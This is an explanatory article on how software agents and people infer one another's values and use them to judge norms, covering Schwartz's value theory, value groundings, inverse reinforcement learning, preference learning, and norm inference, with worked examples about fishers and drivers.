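# How agents infer other agents' values and judge norms by them

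## What it means to judge a norm by someone else's values

Agents that share an environment, whether people, organisations or computer programs, usually share rules too, but they seldom want the same things from those rules. Judging a norm by someone else's values means working out how good or bad a rule looks to another agent, given what that agent cares about and how much. A negotiator does this when drafting an offer that the other side might sign. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently in one environment, have tried to turn this skill into a procedure, drawing on moral philosophy and the psychology of how people understand one another.

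Two fishers, Alice and Bob, work the same water, where some spots yield more than others. Under one possible rule, Alice announces a spot before they set out, and it is hers as long as she goes there. Both know that Alice will fish the best spot and Bob will end the day with less. Alice still approves of the rule and Bob disapproves, and more information about fishing would not settle their disagreement. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a doctoral thesis on software agents that reason about values, scores the rule on the value of achievement, from −1 to 1. Alice gives it 1.0 because she looks only at her own gains. She estimates that Bob would give it −0.87, because she believes he measures success by how far he is ahead of her.

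### Values, norms and the link between them

Much of the computational work takes its definition of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) lists five features on which he finds wide agreement. A value (1) is a belief, (2) concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, (3) applies beyond any particular situation, (4) guides how people select or evaluate behaviour, people and events, and (5) is ranked by importance relative to the person's other values. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

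Elsewhere Schwartz lists a sixth feature, that people act on the relative importance of several values at once. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, novelty and independence. Almost every rule likewise affects more than one value. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions until two of them conflict, so Bob may well rank his values without being able to state the ranking.

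Schwartz sorts values into ten types by the goal behind them, including achievement, security, benevolence (concern for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges the types in a circle on which neighbours tend to be compatible and opposites tend to conflict. For example, pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others. His 1994 evidence covers 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, though 83 of the 97 samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. An agent that knows little about a person can use the circle to make a first guess, such as that someone who prizes achievement probably ranks benevolence lower. But it can't use the circle to work out what achievement means to Bob when he is out on the water.

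A value's grounding, which Montes calls a semantics function, takes an outcome and returns a score for how well it satisfies the value in a given setting. One person may ground the same value differently in different settings. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023), a short paper with the same title as the thesis, gives the example of gender equality, which means equal recognition for equal work in the workplace and an even division of chores at home. Two people who could both sincerely say they favour equality may also ground it differently in the same setting. Alice measures equality by the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly people share income or wealth, and she might believe that Bob uses the ratio of the smaller gain to the larger. If one fisher ends up with eight units and the other with two, the formulas in the thesis give a score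 for equality of 0.4 under Alice's grounding and −0.5 under Bob's.

A value ordering is an agent's ranking of its values by importance, either as a simple order or as numerical weights. An agent that has both groundings and an ordering can rank the options themselves. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls this overall ranking the agent's value system. Other authors use "value system" to mean the ordered set of values.

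A norm here is a prescriptive rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, often under stated conditions. Computer scientists also use the word for conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a group by imitation, but Montes does not use that meaning. The norms in force in a group make up its normative system. Whoever runs a system of software agents can enforce a norm by making the forbidden action impossible or by using penalties and rewards. Schwartz distinguishes norms from values by their scope. A value such as honesty may matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm usually concerns specific actions or situations.

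Most of this research connects general values to particular rules through outcomes. Norms rule out some courses of events and make others more or less likely. A norm is aligned with a value if the outcomes it encourages satisfy the value, as the agent in question grounds it. Montes and colleagues conclude that a norm "is not moral in itself" but is moral to the extent that its effects agree with the values of the society's members. This approach is useful in practice because anyone who can predict what will happen under a rule can evaluate it from any point of view by swapping one scoring function for another. In the simplest version, the result is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

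Many moral philosophers would reject the quoted sentence. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong whatever their effects. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A norm that permitted this would save more lives, but a deontologist would still oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains why counting such rights violations as bad outcomes does not repair the outcome-based view. Someone who merely counts violations must commit one whenever that prevents several others, and the most familiar forms of deontology forbid this. On those views, each person must obey moral norms, but nobody has to maximise obedience overall.

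Alice does not have to settle this dispute to predict Bob's judgement, but she has to know which side he is on. If Bob thinks that a promise binds him whatever the consequences, he will judge a rule that rewards promise-breaking to be wrong however good the catch, and averaging outcomes will not reproduce his judgement. Scoring can take some account of conduct. In the fishers' case, the grounding of benevolence depends on whether a fight or a race took place. But avoiding a fight is then weighed against everything else, so the score cannot represent an absolute prohibition. Relying on outcomes is the modellers' decision and not a requirement of Schwartz's theory, as Montes and colleagues observe, since people apply their values to actions as well as to outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, still to be tested in real settings, that such a model can represent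 the results of human deliberation precisely enough.

### Why an order is less than a set of weights

Alice may have Bob's groundings right and know which value he puts first, yet still be unable to predict what he will choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show why with a driver who values efficiency and sustainability and has two possible routes. The city route is short, but congestion makes it use a lot of fuel. The highway takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. The scores are costs, so a number closer to zero is better.

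| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, weights 2 to 1 | Same weights, time unit halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City route | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |

This driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. Doubling the efficiency score and adding the sustainability score gives −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so this driver prefers the highway. A driver who considered sustainability only to break ties would take the city route because it is quicker. Both drivers would truthfully report that efficiency matters more to them. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so the city route scores higher overall only if efficiency weighs more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as much as sustainability. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether a driver weighs efficiency that heavily.

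Weights have a weakness of their own, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out: the result depends on the units. If the driver counts time in units half as long, every efficiency figure doubles, and the last column shows what happens. With the weights still at 2 to 1, the city route now wins. So "twice as important" is an incomplete statement until somebody says twice as important *per what*. A strict ranking is immune to the problem, but it pays a high price for that, because no saving of fuel, however large, could ever make up for the smallest delay. This makes it the closer match to the deontologist's prohibition, since nothing lower down can outweigh the top value. (It would still accept one breach in order to prevent two.)

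Schwartz leans towards weights, rather than a ranking, as the closer description of how people hold their values. His survey has respondents rate the importance of 56 values one by one. He prefers this to ranking because a ranking forces people to separate values they hold equally dear and to compare values that may seem incommensurable to them. He thinks that in most choices people are only loosely aware of the contradictions between their values and do not weigh them so precisely, though he acknowledges that other researchers disagree. His scale also includes a score of −1 for values that a respondent opposes. The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cannot represent this opposition, because its agents may be indifferent to a value but never want to see it demoted. If Bob dislikes tradition, rather than merely neglecting it, a model with no negative weights will misrepresent his values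 from the start.

### Three ways to get another agent wrong

An agent that tries to see a rule as another agent does can be mistaken about the other's beliefs, groundings or ordering. All three mistakes are possible in the fishers' case.

Bob judges by the facts he has. Alice assumes that when they fish different spots, Bob equates her profit with her spot's yield because he doesn't know what she may have paid to travel between spots. If he does know, she is wrong about his beliefs, and her lead bothers him less than she predicts. She could also be wrong about a grounding. Bob may, like Alice, think of achievement as his own gain and not compare himself with her. Her estimate of −0.87 would then be badly off even if she knew exactly how much achievement matters to him. Montes makes the general point that one agent's expectations about another are only as good as the match between what a value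 means to the other agent and what the first agent believes it means to them.

The thesis's example leaves out the ordering of Bob's values. Alice adds up his scores on five values (equality, achievement, power, benevolence and conformity) as if he cared equally about each, and concludes that he likes the announcement rule best of the three on offer. It totals 0.13, compared with −0.57 for the default, under which the fishers may fight over a spot, and −0.73 for a rule that gives a spot to whoever wins the race to it. If achievement counts double for Bob and nothing else changes, the announcement rule drops to −0.74 and becomes the worst of the three, behind the race at −0.54 and the default at −0.48. Montes presents the plain sum only as an example, and Alice could weight the values however she liked. But her confident opening offer depends on how much Bob cares about each value, the one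 thing about him she has not tried to estimate.

Montes's method also holds fixed Alice's forecast of how the fishers will behave under each rule. It can switch to Bob's beliefs about the resulting situation and to his groundings, but it cannot represent Bob disliking a rule because he expects it to have a different outcome.

Bob's verdict alone is not enough to tell which of these mistakes Alice has made. In Schwartz's example from survey research, a respondent who names protecting free speech as the country's most important goal presumably values openness and tolerance, but the same answer could come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Several combinations of beliefs, groundings and weights can produce the same opinion of a rule, which also makes it hard to learn an agent's weights from its choices.

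### Adopting an ordering, and the ability behind it

Saying that Alice adopts Bob's ordering can mean two things. One is that she simulates it, as the agents in Montes's thesis do when they take another's viewpoint. The program backs up Alice's beliefs, replaces them with her estimate of Bob's, scores the outcome, and restores the originals. Afterwards Alice wants what she wanted before, but she has a prediction of what Bob will think. Montes has negotiation in mind, where an agent needs to make proposals that others might accept, though the same skill is as useful for swindling people as for mediating between them.

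Alternatively, Alice may give Bob's values some weight in her own verdict. If she averaged the two achievement scores for the announcement rule, 1.0 and −0.87, she would get 0.065, and a rule she had rated excellent would seem close to neutral. Averaging assumes that a point on her scale is worth as much as a point on his, which a common range from −1 to 1 does not guarantee. It also assumes that Alice has some reason to count Bob's values, which she would not need if she were only using them for prediction. Whether she has such a reason is a question for moral theory.

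Whichever of these Alice does, she evaluates the rule from a perspective, that of the agent whose beliefs and values she uses. A perspective can also be a chain of agents, as when Alice estimates what Bob believes she thinks of the rule. All this depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to represent another agent's beliefs, goals and values and to reason from them. Children show it from about the age of four, when they begin to pass tests in which a character puts an object somewhere, someone moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it.

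There are two accounts of how people infer other people's mental states. According to theory-theory, they apply an implicit set of general rules about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and let their own mental processes run. Alice's program combines the two. It stores general clauses about what Bob believes, as a theory-theorist would expect, and then runs Alice's own scoring machinery on the results, which is closer to simulation. Either part can fail without the other. A generalisation about Bob may be false, or Alice may fail to set aside something of her own when she switches to his point of view. People are prone to the second error. Andrews (2009), in *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, cites research on people who predict others from their own case and find it hard to set aside what only they know. She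 distinguishes this habit from simulation proper, but a careless simulation would probably go wrong in the same way.

### Do norms come before theory of mind?

The philosopher Kristin Andrews wrote that paper to question an assumption implicit so far, that agents need to understand minds before they can understand norms. She thinks understanding norms comes first. Most everyday prediction, she argues, makes no use of other people's beliefs and desires. People instead predict what someone will do from what they would do themselves, from stereotypes and social roles, or from the person's past behavior and character. These methods fail only when someone does something very unusual. If a calm and sensible colleague is suddenly yelling obscenities at a girl in the street, you have to work out why before you can decide whether to step in.

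Andrews argues that people need some understanding of norms before they can explain behaviour by a person's reasons, an ability that develops together with theory of mind. To look for such an explanation, they must first see the behaviour as an exception of a kind that matters. That takes some grasp of what would have been appropriate, which means understanding a norm, if only implicitly. Andrews supports this conclusion with examples of animals that, on the evidence available to her in 2009, do not attribute reasons to one another. Some chimpanzees share the meat after a group hunt mainly according to how much each hunter contributed, and some capuchin monkeys play risky games, with fingers deep in each other's nostrils, that involve taking turns and avoiding harm.

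She calls the argument merely suggestive, and it has a weakness. Not every surprise breaches a norm (a first encounter with a left-handed person does not), so she needs a way to tell breaches from oddities. She counts an exception as a breach if it prompts a question that calls for the agent's reasons. But she also says the chimpanzees cannot ask for reasons, so it is hard to see how they could recognise a breach by that test.

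If Andrews is right, Alice can learn the fishing rules, notice when Bob breaks one and predict that he will usually keep them without a model of his mind. Her predictions may even be better without one. Andrews cites an experiment in which students predicted how friendly they would be to another student, and those who first thought about their reasons predicted less accurately than those who did not. The experiment tested only predictions about one's own behaviour, and Andrews extends the result to predictions about others. Her worry is reasonable, because people tend to stop looking once they have found one plausible set of reasons.

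Andrews's argument does not change what it takes to judge a norm by someone else's values, because judging whether a rule should exist is different from following it. She also holds that changing norms rationally requires theory of mind, because anyone who proposes a new norm has to justify it, and justifications refer to people's reasons. If Bob has rejected every announcement rule anyone has proposed to him, Alice can expect him to reject the next one from his record alone. When neither of them has lived under a rule, she has no such record and has to consider what he would object to in it.

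## Inferring an agent's value ordering from what it does

Bob has never fished under an announcement rule, so Alice can't see how he responded to one. But he has made many other choices on the water, such as where to fish and when to give way. If his values drove those choices, Alice can try to infer his weights from them and then apply the weights to the new rule. Computer scientists have two main methods for inferring weights, one based on an agent's conduct and the other on comparisons between pairs of options.

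### Conduct and comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A program then finds, by trial and error, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. The observer needs a model of the agent's world that specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Assuming that the agent acts optimally for some unknown reward function, the observer guesses that function, computes how an agent with those rewards would behave, compares the result with what the real agent did, and corrects the guess until the two match.

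Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that this problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which an agent always picks action *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. Any rewards that rank *a* highest fit, whichever of *b* and *c* comes second. This matters for judging norms because a new rule may forbid *a*, and the agent's past choices would not show whether it prefers *b* or *c*.

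Many reward functions can fit the same behavior, so researchers have devised rules for choosing one. Maximum-entropy methods, for example, match the observed frequencies of actions and leave everything else as random as possible. These rules don't provide evidence that the chosen reward function is correct.

Preference-based learning fills part of the gap by asking someone to compare two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and pick the better one. The pairs can include things the agent would never do. The learner looks for a reward function that gives the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher total reward. People's answers aren't perfectly consistent, so many of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that turns the difference between two totals into a probability. If the totals are equal, each trajectory has a 50% chance of being preferred.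 A one-point lead raises the chance to 73% for the trajectory with the higher total, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The drawback of preference-based learning is that it needs someone to make the comparisons.

### What one choice of route reveals

An observer may learn little from a single choice, as the driver choosing between the city and the highway shows. If the weight on efficiency is *w* and the two weights sum to 1, the weight on sustainability is 1 − *w*. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so it leads by 0.8(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w*, or 0.8 − 1.1*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is below 0.727. An observer who sees the driver take the highway can therefore rule out only weights above 0.727. If every weight was equally likely to begin with, there is still a 31% chance that the driver puts more weight on efficiency than on sustainability.

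Watching a perfectly consistent driver choose at the same fork a hundred times adds no information after the first choice, because each choice rules out the same range of *w*. A different trade-off would help. Suppose the slower route on another trip loses 0.3 in efficiency and gains only 0.3 in sustainability. A driver who takes it must have a *w* below 0.5, so that choice would settle which value ranks first.

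Real drivers aren't perfectly consistent, and a logistic choice rule is a common way to allow for this. The probability of taking the highway is 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × lead)), where *s* is the driver's sensitivity to the difference between the routes. At *s* = 0 the driver picks at random, and when *s* is very high the driver nearly always takes the better route. With *s* = 1, a driver whose *w* is 0.3 takes the highway with probability 0.62, and a driver whose *w* is 0.8 takes it with probability 0.48. If the observer initially considers these two weights equally likely, one highway trip raises the probability that *w* is 0.3 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.48), or about 0.56. Five highway trips in a row raise it to 0.78.

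Repetition helps here, but slowly. With *s* = 5, the same evidence would give 0.69 after one trip and 0.98 after five. The observer's confidence should therefore depend on how consistent the driver is, which the observer has to estimate or assume.

### First what a value means, then how much it matters

The routes' scores were known in the calculation, but Alice doesn't know how Bob scores his options. If he backs away from every quarrel, he may weight benevolence heavily, or he may weight it normally but count a raised voice as a fight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to distinguish these possibilities by learning in two steps, using different evidence for each step.

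The first step learns the grounding of each value from comparisons made on that value alone. For instance, experts judge which of two trips is more sustainable, regardless of what they think of the trips overall. They give the size of the difference as a number between 0 and 1 that follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The city route would get 0.57 against the highway on efficiency because it is slightly better, and 0.31 on sustainability because it is clearly worse. A separate neural network for each value adjusts its scores until they reproduce these numbers.

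*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of why it matters how much each option satisfies a value, and not only how the value ranks the options. An agent with two values prefers the first of three options to the second, and the second to the third. Suppose the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on the two values. Weighting the values 0.6 and 0.4 gives totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the agent's ranking. If the third option instead scores (0.3, 0.7), each value on its own still ranks the options as before, but no weights can reproduce the agent's ranking. Preferring the first option to the second requires the first value to weigh more than the second value, while preferring the second option to the third requires the first value to weigh less.

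When the experts give exact amounts, the learned scores are guaranteed to differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels out in any comparison. This holds if the network can represent the true scores, training succeeds fully, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories being scored. But people can't usually give exact amounts, and one suggested alternative is to have them rate each trajectory on a scale. That brings back the problem of units. Stretching the scales of all the values by the same factor does no harm, but if people spread their ratings for sustainability more widely than their ratings for efficiency, the difference will change the weights.

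The second step holds the groundings fixed and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each state. It then compares these frequencies with the real agent's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

All this rests on three assumptions about the agent:

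- The alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of the scores of its steps.
- The agent combines its values in a weighted sum, with no negative weights.
- It chooses rationally by that sum, and other considerations only break ties.

The first assumption suits fuel consumption, which adds up road by road, better than it suits equality. If Alice catches eight units and Bob two on Monday, and the reverse happens on Tuesday, each day is unequal but the two days together are perfectly equal. Adding up daily scores would miss this, unless each state included a running total of the catches. The second assumption excludes absolute prohibitions. Under the third, a driver who takes the highway because her sister lives beside it will look like someone who cares about fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no needs or goals of their own except as tie-breakers.

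The method also requires everyone to share a grounding, which the fishers may not do. If Bob measures achievement by his lead over Alice, he might accept a smaller catch to stop her getting a bigger one. An observer who assumed that achievement meant catch size would conclude that Bob cares little about achievement, when he may care a great deal.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating the occupants, containing the fire and preparing equipment. This world has 1,200 possible states and two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating people scores high on proximity but can score low on professionalism if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building.

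For each value, the researchers generated 10,000 pairs of 50-action trajectories and computed the exact degree of preference from the true scores. The networks' learned scores agreed with the true scores on at least 98.7% of random pairs under each of the six sets of weights used to combine the scores. The researchers then simulated six firefighters, whose weight on professionalism ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The method's second step recovered every weight to within 0.002.

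Much of this precision comes from the set-up. The simulated firefighters were built to obey all three assumptions. The algorithm also had their complete policies, meaning the exact probability of every action in every state, whereas Alice has only seen Bob fish on some days. In practice, an observer would have to estimate those probabilities from a sample, and the experiment does not show how large that sample would need to be.

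The other world is a road network taken from a map of Shanghai, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The groundings were learned almost perfectly, because each value depended on one measurable feature of a road. The learned weights led to exactly the same routes as the true ones, but some of the weights were clearly wrong, as these averages over ten runs show.

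| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel consumption and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads. A driver who cares only about time therefore behaves much like one who also cares a little about fuel. The difference in how the agents chose in the two experiments probably contributed too. The firefighters chose with some randomness, so how often they picked each option showed how close the decision was. The drivers always took their best route, so each choice revealed only which side of a threshold they were on.

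An observer who only wants to predict routes on the existing roads can ignore the errors in the learned weights. The errors matter once a new norm separates values that used to go together. Suppose a proposed rule would raise sustainability by 1 point and lower efficiency by 0.25. The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability at all, so the rule is a loss of about 0.17 under this driver's true weights. The learned weights give a slight gain of 0.148 − 0.112 = 0.036, so someone who relied on them to propose the rule would wrongly expect the driver's support.

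### From one agent to a society

Most people leave too little evidence to estimate their weights individually, so Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) pool evidence across people. They assume one grounding for the whole society and a small number of sets of weights, and assign each person to the set that best reproduces their choices. Their algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's weights, with occasional random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. They judge the result by how many of each person's choices it reproduces and by how much the groups' preferences differ, since groups with the same preferences could be merged.

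Their data come from 388 people in Switzerland, who each answered nine questions about which of two train journeys they would take. The researchers chose and defined the values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort). A journey counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and the trains ran more often. When a journey was better on only one of these, the network could rate either journey as more comfortable.

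A single set of weights for everybody, with practically all the weight on comfort, reproduced 80.7% of the choices. Three sets, one for each group of people, reproduced 84.5%. The algorithm put about 262 people in a group that cared almost only about comfort, 88 in one that gave time a weight of 0.70 and comfort 0.26, and 38 in one that gave cost a weight of 0.89. Although the algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of the whole sample.

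This pattern suggests that the groups correspond to something real, though perhaps not to an ordering of values. The same person may travel on business on Thursday, with her employer paying, and go shopping on Saturday. If her priorities change with the trip, nine answers about one kind of trip show only what she wants from that kind of trip. Schwartz defines values as applying across situations, so those answers would not be enough to establish her values. The paper proposes letting the weights vary with context in future work.

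The heavy weight on comfort is also doubtful. In 28% of the comparisons, the network's meaning of comfort was unconstrained, and the researchers suspect that training adjusted it to fit the choices. When they loosened the requirement to respect the definitions, a single set of weights reproduced 89.5% of the choices and gave cost a weight of 0.35, but the network's meaning of time efficiency then agreed with the researchers' definition in only 64% of comparisons. Evidently, changing the meanings of values can substitute for changing their weights, and vice versa, so a learner will use any slack in one to improve the fit of the other.

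A flexible model that didn't use values did better still, at 96.4%. The authors conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. But the flexible model treated all 388 people as one agent, so either it was memorising many of the answers, or much of the apparent disagreement about values between the three groups is really a preference that the travellers share and a weighted sum can't express.

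*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping to sequences of actions and learns a policy for each group. As it learns, the algorithm keeps collecting agents' comparisons of new trajectories, including ones that its own policies produce. On a smaller version of the firefighter world, with 15 simulated agents, it predicted 96.8% of preferences. A variant that learned its rewards from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5%, but the policies trained on those rewards were useless.

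Finding the right number of groups was harder. With five true value systems among the firefighters, the algorithm usually found four. In a driving world with 14 value systems spread over 28 agents, it found between four and six. The method is meant to merge some value systems, but a person with unusual values may end up with a neighbour's weights.

### When conduct follows a rule

Suppose Bob always stays away from a spot that Alice has announced. He may care about conformity or benevolence, or he may think the rule silly and follow it because everyone does. Anyone inferring values from behavior in a group that already has norms must tell such motives apart. The two-step method only partly solves this problem. It includes norms in its model of the world, for example as a chance that breaking a rule leads to a fine. If the observer knows what penalty Bob expects, the method can separate his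 dislike of fines from his other values. But if he obeys out of respect for the rule, the method will attribute his obedience to whatever value the rule happens to serve.

An older approach infers norms by assuming that a norm applies to everyone, while desires differ from person to person. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes people as using an intuitive theory of this kind. In an example with invented numbers, ten fishers in an unfamiliar harbour all avoid a spot that someone else has announced. If there is no rule and each fisher has an even chance of wanting to avoid the spot, the chance that all ten do so is about 0.1%. If there is a rule and each fisher obeys it 90% of the time, the chance is about 35%, so the observations favour a rule by more than 300 to 1.

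Suppose Bob is one of the ten, and that under the rule, people who want to keep away do so 95% of the time and people who don't want to still do so 85% of the time. Seeing Bob obey raises the probability that he wants to keep away only from 50% to 53%, while seeing him break the rule would lower it to 25%. So when nearly everyone follows a norm, an observer learns much more about a person's own values from a breach than from compliance.

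The 2019 paper tested whether people reason this way. Its 200 American participants read about a diner who leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it, and about a pedestrian who drops paper in the street. In each story, a bystander sees this and either objects or says nothing. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and that each character had certain desires. They thought a norm was less likely after the breach, but the bystander's objection made them think it more likely than they had just after the breach. They also expected a norm to affect people's behaviour regardless of their desires. Models that left out either norms or desires predicted participants' judgements less well.

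The results were less clear on how people think norms and desires are connected. In the littering story, the best model had norms affecting actions both directly and by changing what people want. In the tray story, two simpler models did slightly better. Many participants were also already sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, which left little room to measure learning. And agreement between people isn't proof of a norm, since the ten fishers might share a value or might all know that the spot is dangerous.

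Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to estimate how both values and norms influence a single agent. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Each simulated proposer has one demand based only on its values, which depends on how it ranks wealth against fairness. It has another based on the norm, which is halfway between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. Its actual demand is a weighted average of the two.

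Proposers with different values can make the same demand. Suppose a proposer has seen a demand for 700 out of 1,000 rejected and one for 500 accepted, so the norm stands at 600, and it now demands 650. It may be ignoring the norm and following values that favour 650, giving equal weight to the norm and to values that favour 700, or giving the norm three-quarters of the weight and having values that favour 800. If the responder rejects this demand, the norm falls to 575, and these three possible proposers would next demand 650, about 638 and about 631 respectively. The observer can tell them apart only because the norm moved.

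Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. When the observer had seen at most four rounds, an average of 69 combinations of values and norm-following fitted a proposer's demands equally well. After ten rounds, only 57% of cases had a single best answer, even though the observer knew the exact formula by which the proposers decided. The observer then played further rounds as the responder, choosing replies that moved the norm to levels it had not reached before. This raised the share to 87% but took about eight extra rounds. Asking counterfactual questions instead, such as what the proposer would demand next if an earlier offer had met with the opposite reply, raised it to 84% with fewer than two questions on average. They suspect that real people would find such questions hard to answer.

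The agents were only a rough substitute for people. By the tenth round they demanded 647 on average, compared with 584 in the human experiments used for calibration. The model's definition of a norm is also a problem, because a purely selfish proposer would also lower its demands after a rejection, to avoid getting nothing. The estimate of how much an agent cares about norms would then partly measure its fear of losing money.

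Later research has handled norms in other ways. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues cite 2022 work by Peschl and colleagues that used inverse reinforcement learning to learn rewards that comply with norms, along with preferences that reflect different value systems. The methods that Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues developed for societies do not estimate a separate weight for following norms, so they attribute any influence of norms on choices to values.

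### What behaviour alone cannot settle

In all these studies the researchers assumed in advance how the agent turns its values into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) showed that an observer has to make such an assumption. Behaviour depends on both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it, and the observer sees only the behaviour. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' summary, estimating what an agent wants requires "normative assumptions".

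With a sensitivity of 1, the five highway trips raised the probability that the driver's weight on efficiency was 0.3, rather than 0.8, from 0.5 to 0.78. If the driver is instead perverse and tends to choose the route he considers worse, with a sensitivity of −1, the same trips lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.18. The trips don't show which kind of driver he is. More data won't help either, because a perverse driver with the opposite values behaves exactly like a sensible one in every choice he could face.

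Simplicity gives only the slightest reason to reject the story of the perverse driver, because it differs from the sensible story by just two minus signs, one on his values and one on his way of choosing. An even simpler story is that the driver wants nothing and just has a habit of taking the highway. This is why the title mentions Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

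A better reply is to accept the need for assumptions and defend them. Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out drivers who try to waste time and fuel, and nobody seriously believes that most drivers do. But a driver who takes the highway out of habit, or because she misjudges how long it takes, is still roughly rational, and she will mislead an observer who takes every trip as evidence of her values. The ultimatum-game study also shows that good assumptions may not be enough, since many cases stayed ambiguous even with the right formula.

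Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set an easier goal, which is to find a reward function that ranks the options in the same way as the agent's true one. This works well for predicting behaviour. If two accounts of Bob's values imply the same behaviour under every possible rule, Alice can use either to predict what he will do. But to judge a norm by his values, she needs to know whether it serves what he cares about, and the two accounts can imply opposite answers. For example, a rule that makes the highway compulsory would be good for the sensible driver and bad for the perverse one, even though both would have taken the highway most of the time anyway.

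People seem to infer one another's motives fairly well, which suggests that they start with suitable assumptions. Participants' judgments in the tray and littering experiments largely matched a model in which desires and norms both shape action. An observer could borrow such assumptions from psychology when the other agent is human, but they would be harder to justify for a software agent, whose designers may have given it quite a different way of making decisions.

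Alice could also ask Bob why he gave way. His answer would be behaviour too, so to interpret it she would need assumptions about how candid he is and how well he knows his own reasons. These differ from the assumptions she needs to interpret his fishing, so if both kinds of evidence led to the same weights, she would have more reason to trust those weights.

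## Inferring an agent's value ordering from what it says and feels

Alice's most direct way to learn how Bob ranks his values is to ask him. He can tell her about situations he has never been in, which she can't learn about from his past conduct. But he can also flatter himself, leave things out or mislead her on purpose.

### Questionnaires

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire yields an ordering of a person's values without asking them to rank the values directly. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Three descriptions measure each of 19 values, which are a finer division of Schwartz's ten types. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which used the questionnaire with 959 people in the United States, follows the standard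 scoring. It averages each person's ratings for each value and expresses the result relative to that person's overall average. Sorting the 19 scores gives the ordering.

The second step matters because some people agree with almost everything. Suppose Bob averages 5.2 on achievement and 5.0 overall, while Alice averages 4.4 on achievement and 3.6 overall. Bob rated achievement higher than Alice did, but after subtracting each person's overall average, its score is 0.2 for Bob and 0.8 for Alice, so it stands out more among her values.

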